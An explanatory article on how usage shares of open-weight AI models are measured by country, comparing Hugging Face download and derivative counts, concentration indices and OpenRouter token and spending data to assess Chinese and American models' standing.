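# Open-weight AI models: usage shares by country and the spread of frontier capabilities

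## Open-weight models and the meaning of a usage share

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can run after downloading its trained parameters. Well-known examples are Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and people can use it only through a service, as with most of the models behind ChatGPT.

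Use of open-weight models has grown very fast since 2024, and over the same period Chinese developers overtook American ones as the leaders among them. The evidence for such claims is nearly always a usage share, which is the percentage of downloads, text or money that a group of models accounts for. These shares are hard to compare, because two correct figures for the same month can differ by a factor of three if they count different things.

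### Weights, tokens and hosts

Most current AI models are neural networks, in which layers of simple processing units pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training adjusts them whenever the model makes a mistake on an example. "Parameters" is a slightly wider term that includes a few other learned numbers, but in practice both words refer to the files that a developer either publishes or keeps private.

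Running a trained model on new input is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so one question may use a few dozen tokens on one model and many thousands on another. Token counts therefore measure how much text a model processes, which is only loosely related to how many tasks people complete with it.

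Inference also needs hardware. A small model runs on a laptop, but the largest need servers full of specialised chips, so most users of large models rent access from a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers. Customers' software usually reaches the host through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which programs exchange requests and answers. An API router, such as OpenRouter, passes requests to many models and hosts through a single interface. Only the developer and its chosen partners can host a closed model, whereas any company with the hardware can host an open-weight model, subject to the licence, and may not have to pay the developer.

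The first and most expensive stage of training produces a base model, which other people then adapt into derivatives. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on extra data, or quantise it, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper machines. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as a derivative only if it inherits the weights of an earlier model, not if it merely copies another's architecture or code.

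The test is sensible, but it misses distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of Meta's Llama models on the outputs of its own R1 model and released the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Its weights derive from an American model, but much of its reasoning skill came from a Chinese one.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed

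Developers and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

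That last requirement causes confusion. The definition accepts a full description of any data that a developer cannot lawfully or practically share, but Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?*, writes that the definition includes the training data as a key element. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It reserves "fully open source" for systems that release the training data itself, and gives the OLMo models of the American research institute Ai2 as an example.

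Most downloadable models meet neither standard. Bengio and colleagues class Llama as only open-weight, because it has restrictive licence conditions and comes without its training code. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets the minimum for an open-weight release at the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

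Even writers who know the difference sometimes call open-weight models "open-source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, explains that "open-weight" is the right term for most of these models, but it also credits Z.AI with China's "first open-source trillion-parameter model".

For measuring usage, the distinction between closed and open-weight models matters more than the one between open-weight and open-source models. The developer of a closed model can log and total the requests that pass through its service, though it may publish only the flattering totals. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot recall them and, as Tse and colleagues point out, can no longer observe what people do with the model. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, for example, has no reason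 to report its usage.

### Three meanings of "country"

Suppose an insurance company in São Paulo drafts letters to its customers with an open-weight model released by a Chinese company. The insurer does not want to buy chips, so it pays an American host to run the model on servers in Virginia.

The use of that model belongs to three different countries:

- By **model origin**, the country where the organisation that released the model has its headquarters, it is Chinese.
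- By **user location**, the country of the person or firm that uses the model, it is Brazilian.
- By **server location**, the country where the computation happens, it is American.

A chart of "AI use by country" might be based on any of these measures, and the choice would determine which country the same letters count toward. If the host moves the work to a data centre in São Paulo, the server location changes to Brazil and the other two measures stay the same. If the insurer replaces the Chinese model with an American one, only the model origin changes.

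The insurer pays the American host, and if the licence requires no fee, the Chinese developer earns nothing from the letters. China can therefore have a high share by model origin without earning any revenue from abroad. It can also have that share without receiving any data, since the text of the letters travels between Brazil and Virginia.

Most published comparisons use the model-origin sense because it is the easiest to establish, though it still takes some judgement. Longpre and colleagues looked up each organisation's headquarters by hand, and they needed extra categories for online groups with no home country and for individuals, to whom they assigned no nationality to protect privacy. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, sort developers into the United States, China and Europe, and call headquarters an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the nationality of the people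 who did the work. With only three regions, some placements inevitably look odd. For example, AI21 Labs, which has its main office in Tel Aviv, appears under the United States.

Downloads of derivative models can also be counted in two ways. When someone downloads a version of Qwen that a hobbyist in Germany fine-tuned, the credit can go to the hobbyist or to Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues regard both methods as valid and use each for different purposes. The choice can change a national total considerably, but headline figures rarely come with a note on which method was used.

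### A share is a fraction

A usage share is one group's part of a stated total, measured in a stated unit over a stated period. If any of these is missing, the percentage has no definite meaning. At least seven units are in use.

| Unit | What adds to the count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | A computer fetches the model's files | Whether anyone then runs the model, and how much |
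| Derivatives | Someone publishes an adapted version | Adaptations that firms keep to themselves |
| Tokens | A host or router processes text and reports it | Text that passes through private servers |
| Spending | A customer pays for access | Free use, and what firms spend on running models themselves |
| Site visits | Someone opens a chatbot's website | Use through APIs and other companies' products |
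| Users | A person or firm uses a product at least once in the period | How heavily each one uses it |
| Papers | Researchers report using a model | Nearly all commercial use |

Site visits and user counts also usually measure use of a product rather than an individual model. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface and other software, so a visit to its website does not show which model answered.

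Competition authorities have faced the same difficulty. For ordinary goods, they can compare sales by value or number of units. Because much digital use is free, the European Commission's revised guidance also accepts users, visits, time spent, downloads and transactions, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *European Commission adopts revised market definition notice*. Lexgo's *Commission steers market definition to the 21st century* gives the rule of thumb that the most telling figures are those companies in a market rely on in their everyday business. For AI models, that would favour tokens and spending, since hosts bill for tokens and downloads earn no revenue. The rule suits questions about market power, but counting derivatives would better show which models researchers build on.

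An invented example shows how much usage shares can differ depending on the unit. Open-weight model X and closed model Y are the only two models on a router. In one month, X serves 300 tokens at $1 each and Y serves 100 tokens at $10 each. (Real prices are a tiny fraction of this.) Several firms have also downloaded X and process another 900 tokens on private servers, which the router does not record.

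| | Model X | Model Y | Share of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on the router | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Spending on the router | $300 | $1,000 | 23% |
| All tokens, private servers included | 1,200 | 100 | 92% |

All three percentages are correct. An investor who wants to know where the money goes should look at the 23%. The 75% measures what the router's customers choose, and the 92% is X's share of all the text the two models process. Outside an invented example, nobody can calculate that last figure, because nobody can count the 900.

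The gap between the first two rows comes entirely from price. If *s* is X's share of the router's tokens and Y costs *r* times as much per token, then X's share of spending is *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). With *s* at 0.75 and *r* at 10, that gives 0.75 / 3.25, or 23%. At these prices, X would need 91% of the tokens to account for half the spending. If Y's developer cuts its price to $5, X's share of spending rises to 37.5% without any change in usage.

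A usage share can mislead through its denominator as well as its unit. X is the only open-weight model on the router, so a press release could truthfully report that it has a 100% share of open-weight tokens there. The period matters too. A running total since 2023 still counts use that ended long ago, while a monthly figure can swing with one popular release.

Counting downloads would give yet another result. Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment can count as a single download if a firm fetches the files only once. The 900 private tokens, three quarters of X's real use, might then appear as only a few downloads. A country's share also depends on whether tokens are assigned by model origin or by server location. Suppose X is Chinese and Y is American, the router's hosts all run their servers in the United States, and the private servers are in Brazil. China then accounts for 92%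 of all tokens by model origin and none by server location.

### Frontier and diffusion

The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date. Developers may have stronger unreleased models, but these do not count unless stated otherwise. The frontier keeps moving, so a model that is at the frontier in spring can be well below it by winter. Few open-weight models come close. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to what they call a narrow subset whose capabilities in areas relevant to risk approach or match the frontier. The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to reach a level that a closed model has already reached.

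Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the few who first have it to many users. Published weights make diffusion possible, but someone still has to find the hardware, run the model and use it for a task that needs the capability.

Whether a usage share shows that frontier capability has spread depends on what the model can do, what its users do with it, and what they used before. In the invented example, X handles 92% of all tokens, but it might be a small model that sorts incoming e-mail, while the people who need frontier capability pay ten times as much for Y. If X matches Y on difficult work and its users give it such work, the 900 private tokens are good evidence of diffusion of a kind that no router would record. But if those users were customers of Y until the previous month, X's share has risen without the capability reaching anyone new. Capability can also spread while the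 open-weight share falls, for example if Y becomes cheap and thousands of firms that had never used a frontier model sign up for it.

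## Counting downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face

Much of the evidence that China leads in open-weight models comes from one website, the Hub, which the American company Hugging Face runs. Developers post model files there for anyone to download. The Hub's logs go back to 2020 and are the longest record of demand for open-weight models. China's share comes out at 17%, 41% or 56%, depending on the choices made in calculating national shares from these logs.

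### From a file request to a national share

A model on the Hub is stored in a folder called a repository, and a large model's weights may fill dozens of files. To avoid counting one model many times, Hugging Face counts requests for a single "query file", usually a short configuration file named config.json. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every request for that file counts, including "HEAD" requests, which retrieve a file's details but not the file itself. Much software sends a HEAD request each time it starts, to check that its stored copy is current, so some counted downloads transfer no weights.

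The rule can also undercount downloads. A program that fetches the weights without the query file adds nothing to the count, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* For GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, Hugging Face instead counts every file, so copying a whole repository registers as several downloads.

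Hugging Face does not remove repeat requests by the same user from the daily download figures it exports, according to its *Hub documentation*. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at the company, used internal logs that count each user at most once per model per day. They also excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the Hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of downloads.

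Automated requests can inflate a model's download count over time, even at one download a day. For example, automated tests for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, repeatedly download OPT-125M, a small, old model from Meta that hardly anyone uses for anything else. To limit the effect of such traffic, Longpre and colleagues count only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time.

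If a firm's test system loads the same new model 200 times a day for two years, the raw count is 146,000 downloads. Counting only one download per day reduces this to 730, and the age limit halves that to 365.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Longpre and colleagues tested the age limit by removing it and, separately, by shortening it from a year to six months. Without a limit, early models such as Google's BERT keep a large share of downloads years after newer ones have replaced them. With the six-month limit, the main trends look the same but sharper. All versions lack the history of models that were no longer public when the team collected the data, because the team could not reconstruct it.

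The next choice is whether a derivative counts for its uploader or for the maker of the base model. Under the second method, as described in the revision, the team traces each downloaded model back through its listed "parents" until it reaches a model with no known parent, then credits the downloads to that model's developer and country. If a model lists several parents, only the first counts. If it lists none, the uploader keeps the credit, so the statistics can miss a derivative's Chinese or American origin when the uploader omits the base model, whether carelessly or deliberately.

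The weekly ranking chart in Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* mixes the two methods. It labels new models by their uploader's location, but it can label popular derivatives by the location of the base model's maker.

The last step is to assign each organisation to the country of its headquarters. Individuals and online groups have no headquarters, and together they account for more downloads than any country.

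### China at 17%

Longpre and colleagues' dataset covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. It includes every kind of model on the Hub, including chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers. The shares for the final year were as follows.

| Origin of the uploader | Share of downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Individuals with no affiliation | 33.8% |
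| International or online groups | 23.8% |
| China | 17.1% |
| United States | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 3.6% |
| India | 3.4% |
| All others | 2.5% |

This was the first time Chinese developers had passed American ones in the dataset. Over the whole period since 2020, with the same age limit, the United States had 27.5% and China 6.3%, so the change was large. But China's lead was only 1.3 points, and two features of the method could easily shift it by more than that.

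These shares count downloads by uploader, who may not be the model's original developer. In the accompanying ranking of developers, lmstudio-community comes first with 16.4% of all downloads. It is an online group that converts other developers' models into formats suited to home computers. DeepSeek comes second with 9.6%. Together with two similar repackagers, comfy and mlx-community, lmstudio-community accounts for over 22% of downloads. If half of lmstudio-community's downloads were versions of Chinese models, crediting the original developers would raise China's share from 17% to 25%. The American share would also rise, by an amount that depends on how much Llama and Gemma (Google's open-weight family) the group repackages.

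The other is the cut-off date. The shares for the final year include only models created in August 2024 or later, which excludes Llama 3.1, one of Meta's most popular models, released in July 2024, but includes Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, released that September. A window that opened a month or two earlier would have included both.

The age limit is also based on a model's upload date rather than its original release date. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, ranks second among the "new" models of 2024–25, evidently because someone uploaded it again.

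I would be a mistake to dismiss the comparison on these grounds.

The rise from a few per cent to level with the United States is far too large to be explained by a one-month difference in the window. It is less clear which country was ahead in August 2025.

### Measuring concentration

Economists have two standard ways to express how unevenly a total is divided. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

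HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of all participants' shares, which gives the largest participants most of the weight. With shares written as fractions, a monopoly scores 1 and a market of countless tiny participants scores close to 0. Competition authorities usually multiply the score by 10,000. The Gini coefficient compares every participant with every other, and runs from 0, when all have equal shares, towards 1, when one has everything.

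The HHI and the Gini coefficient can give opposite results. If two developers each have half of all downloads, the HHI is 0.5 and the Gini coefficient is 0. Add 98 developers whose models nobody downloads, and the HHI stays at 0.5 while the Gini coefficient rises to 0.98. Most models on the Hub have almost no downloads, so a high Gini coefficient is nearly guaranteed, and the HHI is the better guide to whether a few developers dominate.

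Longpre and colleagues show that Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads until late 2022. The release of Stable Diffusion then led thousands of hobbyists to publish adapted image generators, and concentration fell steeply. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from about a fifth to more than half. In 2025 concentration began to rise again among models, developers and countries, as DeepSeek and Qwen together reached 14% of downloads. The rise also appears when the age limit is six months instead of a year.

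The paper puts the HHI in 2021 at around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but the two figures appear to be swapped. The HHI is a sum of squared shares, so grouping developers by country cannot lower it, and an American share above 60% contributes more than 0.36 by itself.

National HHIs also depend heavily on how they count individuals and online groups not assigned to a country. With the 2024–25 shares in the table above, the index is about 0.23 if all unaffiliated individuals count as one "country" and all online groups as another. It is 0.06 if they count as thousands of separate participants, and 0.32 if they are excluded and the remaining shares are scaled up to 100%. Each method is valid, but comparing results from different methods would suggest a large change in concentration where there was none.

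In its spring report on the state of open source, Hugging Face (2026) attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. This much-quoted figure seems to be a mistake. Longpre and colleagues report the same percentage, but for the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. Downloads are very concentrated either way.

### The ATOM Report's count of language models

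Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent text-generating models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and the "embedding" models that search engines use to compare texts, because small specialised models can dominate download counts without having much influence on the technology. This narrows the scope considerably, since text generation accounted for only about a fifth of 2025 downloads among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined in detail.

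Their list also covers only models from known developers in the United States, China and Europe, so it leaves out the individuals and repackagers who make up over half of the broader count. The table below shows cumulative totals since November 2023. The last column and the bottom two rows are calculated from the others.

| | By March 2025 | By March 2026 | Added in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 1,053 million |
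| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 546 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 98 million |
| China's share | 29% | 56% | 62% |
| HHI of the three regions | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

China passed the United States in total downloads in late July 2025. Most of China's downloads are of one company's models, with Qwen accounting for 942 million of 1,150 million, or 82%. The American total is somewhat less concentrated, with Meta's Llama accounting for 476 million of 723 million, or 66%.

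The HHI for March 2026 is 0.45, the sum of the squares of the three shares (0.565, 0.355 and 0.080). The lowest possible value with three regions is 0.33. The index rose from 0.39 a year earlier largely because Europe's share fell from 19% to 8%, which left two large players where there had been three of more comparable size. Chinese dominance explains less of the rise, since the leader's share hardly changed, from 52% for the United States in March 2025 to 56% for China in March 2026.

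The growth after mid-2025 needs some caution because the method of counting downloads changed. For the period up to 10 July 2025, Lambert and Brand used historical data from Hugging Face and filtered out anomalous spikes. From August 2025 they added figures from their own daily record of the public counters without filtering them, so any burst of automated traffic would have stayed in the data. This change came within weeks of China moving ahead, and most of the growth followed it. Qwen alone went from 325 million downloads in September 2025 to 942 million six months later.

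Users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* found that some public all-time download totals had fallen from one day to the next, which cannot happen in a true running total. A reply suggests treating such drops as revisions to the counter. If daily downloads are calculated from the change in these totals, a revision can look like a fall or surge in demand that never happened.

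Derivatives provide a partial check on download counts, because adapting and publishing a model takes more effort than requesting a file. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a tag in which the uploader names the base model. They count only those with more than five lifetime downloads and exclude files that repackage a model for home computers. By this count, Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%, as developers moved on from the French company Mistral's early models.

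Alibaba accounts for most of China's share of derivatives too. Its Qwen models made up 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, while models from all other Chinese developers made up about 1%. Llama's share had fallen to 11% by then, from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Spam can distort derivative counts too. Qwen first ranked top in June 2024, but Lambert and Brand attribute that month's spike mostly to spam that got through their filter.

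Other counts show the same trend. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford University analysis, which found that 63% of new fine-tuned models on the Hub in September 2025 had a Chinese base. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a South Korean think tank's count of 1,845 models that accounts in South Korea published between January and August 2026. Of these, 49% had a Chinese base, up from 22% in 2025, and 36% had an American one. But all of these counts use the Hub, so they would share any bias in who publishes there.

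The number of derivatives depends on the definition. In spring 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if you include every model with a Qwen tag.

### Adoption relative to size

Total downloads favour small models, which run on ordinary machines and turn up in many automated tests. They also favour models that have been available for longer. To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand propose the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

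RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D* is model *m*'s total downloads *t* days after its release, and *C*₁₀ is the total for the tenth-ranked model in the same size class, *b*, at the same age. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of that tenth-ranked model. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place over the average because one very popular model can raise a class's average about tenfold relative to the median.

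For example, Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that Alibaba released in February 2026, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-place mark for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters at that age was 500,000, so its score was 2.4 million / 500,000 = 4.8, which indicates a strong but not exceptional launch.

Some American models do exceptionally well on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B scored 19.4 after two weeks. Two prominent Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.AI's GLM 4.7, were still below 1 after 90 days. Lambert and Brand infer from this that American models are relatively popular, even long after release.

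The evidence for a national pattern is weak. GLM-5, also from Z.AI, scored 20.2 after 30 days. The scores also depend on the competition within each size class. After 90 days, GPT-OSS 120B had 10.3 million downloads and a score of 21.7. Kimi K2.5, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 10.4 million downloads but scored 9.6, because the tenth-place mark in its class was more than twice as high as in GPT-OSS 120B's.

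An early score can also miss most of a model's downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, but 16 million in Lambert and Brand's ranking of 23 May 2026. A late jump of that size could come from automated systems as easily as from new users. The metric does show convincingly that American developers can still release a widely downloaded model, which is easy to miss in the cumulative totals because Qwen is so far ahead.

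### Why the published shares differ

Hugging Face's spring 2026 report gives Chinese models 41% of downloads over the past year, which falls between the other figures of 17% and 56%. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%.

A fourth figure comes from Longpre and colleagues' project, which also produced the 17%. A table reproduced in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives China 44.2% of downloads in 2025 and the United States 27.9%, again counting only models in their first year. The table's percentages and totals imply about 6.1 billion downloads in one year, nearly three times what the paper counts over five, probably because the table uses public counters, which include repeat requests. In a footnote, Longpre and colleagues say their online dashboard uses this less precise public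 data and gives "slightly different results". China's share is 27 points higher in the table than in the paper, though part of that gap may come from the different months covered or from how the table credits derivatives.

| Source | Period | What counts | China | United States | China's part of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | All model types, new models only, repeats removed | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
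| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads on the Hub | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| The Decoder | 2025 | All model types, new models only, repeats probably included | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models from three regions | 56% | 36% | 61% |

The last column gives China's share of Chinese and American downloads combined. This share ranges from 52% to 61%, a much narrower range than the 17% to 56% when downloads from everyone else are included. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many downloads belong to everyone else.

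Everyone else has 67% in the first row but only 22.5% in the second. Excluding unaffiliated individuals and online groups from the first row and rescaling the remaining shares gives China 40% and the United States 37%, very close to Hugging Face's figures. The match may be a coincidence, since the two periods overlap by only about six months, but changing the denominator is enough on its own to raise China's share from 17% to 40%.

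The gap between Hugging Face's 41% and Lambert and Brand's 56% owes more to the choice of models than to the period covered. Lambert and Brand leave out the image generators and other tools in which Qwen has less of a lead, along with models from every country outside the three regions. Matching the dates widens the gap, because their totals give China 62% of new downloads over almost the same twelve months as Hugging Face's figure.

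Repeat requests probably also explain part of the difference between the two counts. In the first count, which removes repeats, DeepSeek had about twice Qwen's share of downloads in 2024–25. In Lambert and Brand's count, which includes them, DeepSeek had 128 million downloads in January 2026 and Qwen had 942 million by March. Qwen has many small models, which automated systems tend to download repeatedly. The first count also misses some of Qwen's use because it credits downloads to the uploader, and people who run Qwen at home often get it from a repackager.

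The head-to-head comparison is the most informative measure of which country's models developers choose, and China leads in every version of it. The 17% figure is a better measure of how much of the activity on the Hub goes through Chinese organisations' own pages.

### Figures from late 2026

*Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026) cites an August 2026 report from Hugging Face for the claim that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The Qwen figure is over three times the all-time total that Lambert and Brand recorded for it up to March. At its February 2026 pace of about 154 million a month, Qwen would have had roughly 0.9 billion downloads in six months. Demand may have more than tripled, but it is more likely that the larger figure includes models or requests that the smaller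 one leaves out.

Hugging Face published its next report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November. A summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), reports over 170,000 Qwen derivatives. It also describes a Western revival in the autumn, with 2.44 million downloads for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 1.25 million for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B. These download counts are respectable for launches but far too small to change the cumulative totals.

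### What downloads miss

People can also get models outside Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand say that meaningful traffic can flow through ModelScope, a Chinese platform that Alibaba runs. Users in China have good reason to prefer it, so Hugging Face's download counts probably understate the use of Chinese models there. Cloud companies also keep their own copies of popular models, and Hugging Face doesn't log their customers' use of those copies.

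A bigger problem is that a single download may serve millions of people or none. Lambert and Brand mention a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that went from zero to 27% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter within about a month, without a comparable number of downloads.

Automated tests distort the count in the opposite direction by inflating the numbers for small models. Developers often use a small model to check that their software works with a whole model family, and each check may register as a download. Filtering out repeat downloads and old models reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it, because a test that runs once a day on a new model passes both filters.

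Lambert and Brand argue that the other available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends, but Longpre and colleagues warn in their revision against reading national download shares as measures of geopolitical strength or commercial value. Both positions are reasonable, because several imperfect measures all show Chinese models gaining ground quickly in 2025, but the errors in any one percentage do not cancel out in a known way. Leaving out ModelScope lowers China's share, automated requests for small Qwen models raise it, and nobody outside the companies concerned can say which effect is larger.

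## Counting tokens and spending on OpenRouter

Unlike download counts, a router's records measure how much people use each model, because every request passes through the router and users pay for most of them. OpenRouter publishes detailed usage figures. In late November 2026, open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens on its platform, but closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending.

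### How a request becomes a statistic

A developer who opens an OpenRouter account receives an API key, a code that identifies the account in every request. To use a DeepSeek model, for example, she has her software send OpenRouter the prompt, the key and the model's name. OpenRouter forwards the request to a host that runs the model, returns the answer and charges her account.

Many hosts on OpenRouter can offer the same popular open-weight model. *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (Zhang, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr, reports that 50 hosts offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, the most used model on the platform. Their prices range from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens, a 17-fold difference for the same weights. Customers pay more for hosts that answer faster, handle more simultaneous requests or use software tools more reliably.

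OpenRouter needs to know the model, the host and the number of tokens to bill customers, but it does not need to keep the text. Accounts that require zero data retention, meaning that nobody stores their text, made up 22% of spending in the past year, up from 9% the year before, according to Zhang. The usage data therefore include good records of how much each model processed, but much weaker evidence of what the work was.

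OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) put their number at over 5 million in December 2025. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) describes them as eager to be at the frontier, whereas the data company YipitData considers them price-sensitive and quick to switch to whichever model gives the most tokens per dollar. The traffic fits YipitData's description better. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) covers about six weeks of OpenRouter's daily figures, in which roughly 80% of the volume went to models that charge under $1 per million input tokens and 3.3% went to models that charge $5 or more.

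### From a third of tokens to more than three quarters

Aubakirova and Midha's study covered more than 100 trillion tokens. By late 2025, open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter, according to the summary *2025 AI Ecosystem*. The share of Chinese open-weight models had risen from 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks, though it was usually lower. Over half of open-weight tokens went to creative role-play, with programming second. The paper version, *State of AI* (2026), notes that many people assume productivity tasks dominate.

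OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3,130 trillion tokens and 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026. The token count was about 25 times the previous twelve months' 127 trillion. The number of hosts rose from 78 to 131 over the year, and about 1.8 new models went live each day.

| | Week of December 1, 2025 | Week of November 23, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 5.4 trillion | 250 trillion | 46-fold |
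| Open-weight share | 31% | 78% | |
| Open-weight tokens | 1.7 trillion | 195 trillion | 116-fold |
| Closed tokens | 3.7 trillion | 55 trillion | 15-fold |

The last two rows and the growth column are calculated from the first two rows. Closed models lost more than two thirds of their share, but their traffic grew 15-fold. Most of the open-weight tokens in November cannot be work that customers moved from closed models, because closed models had far too little traffic a year earlier. They come from uses that hardly existed on the platform then.

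Nearly half of the year's 3.13 quadrillion tokens came in the last eight full weeks, so an annual share from this report mostly reflects usage in the autumn.

Chinese models account for most of the open-weight traffic. Seven of the ten most used open-weight developers are based in China, and 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) puts their combined share of open-weight tokens at 83% over the year and 87% in the last eight weeks. DeepSeek alone had 46% over the year. Chinese open-weight models had roughly two thirds of all tokens on the platform in November, since 87% of 73%, the open-weight share in the week of November 9, is 64%, and 87% of 78% is 68%. Zhang opens his article by crediting them with nearly 80% of all tokens, but that is the share of open-weight models from every country.

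This estimate is rough because it applies an eight-week average to single weeks and leaves out any closed Chinese models and Chinese developers below the top ten.

### What the spending shares imply about price

OpenRouter reports that closed models take "nearly three-quarters" of spending. If that means 74%, open-weight models process 78% of the tokens for 26% of the money. Dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives its price relative to the platform's average:

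- closed: 0.74 / 0.22 = 3.36
- open-weight: 0.26 / 0.78 = 0.33

A closed token costs about 10.1 times as much as an open-weight one. Given the platform's average price of $0.14 per million paid tokens, this implies roughly $0.47 per million closed tokens and $0.05 per million open-weight ones.

The ratio of ten is approximate because the 78% share is for a single week, while OpenRouter does not say what period the spending share covers. Using the 73% share from two weeks earlier lowers the ratio to 7.7.

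Free tokens also raise the ratio, because they count towards the open-weight share of use but add nothing to spending. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the live table on its website, includes a free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from Nvidia, with 4.56 trillion tokens in the week to December 7. If Nemotron accounts for most of the free tokens, excluding them makes little difference. It has about 2% of the platform's tokens, and without those the ratio drops from 10.1 to 9.8. "Eight to ten times" is a fair summary of the ratio.

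The ratio also compares all use of closed models with all use of open-weight models, and the open-weight use includes a lot of simple work that nobody would give to an expensive model. The price gap between two particular models can be much wider. Zhang puts the price that customers actually pay at about $0.02 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and $0.59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, nearly 30 times as much.

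Both models are used to write code, a category OpenRouter calls software implementation. In October and November, the DeepSeek model had 33% of the tokens in this category, while Opus 5.5 had 3.5% of the tokens and 27% of the spending. The two models' average prices suggest that the DeepSeek model had about 9% of the spending.

Chinese open-weight models win more than low-priced work. Zhang reports that Anthropic's share of spending on programming tasks fell from 76% in January 2026 to 39% in November. Moonshot AI, Z.AI and DeepSeek together took 34%, up from 4% a year earlier. Customers have the most reason to pay for quality in programming, so this change is better evidence of rising capability than the token share is.

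### Why agents inflate the count

Software agents explain much of the 25-fold growth. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to finish a task, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. OpenRouter identifies agents with a classifier that scores each API key's behavior from 0 to 1 on seven weighted signals, including how often the key calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Keys at 0.5 or above count as agentic, keys below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed. The label does not show who is using a key, and a person may be closely supervising one labeled agentic.

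| October 2026 | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |
| Turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that use a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median gap between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |

In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending and 21% of requests. In December 2025, they accounted for about a fifth of both tokens and spending.

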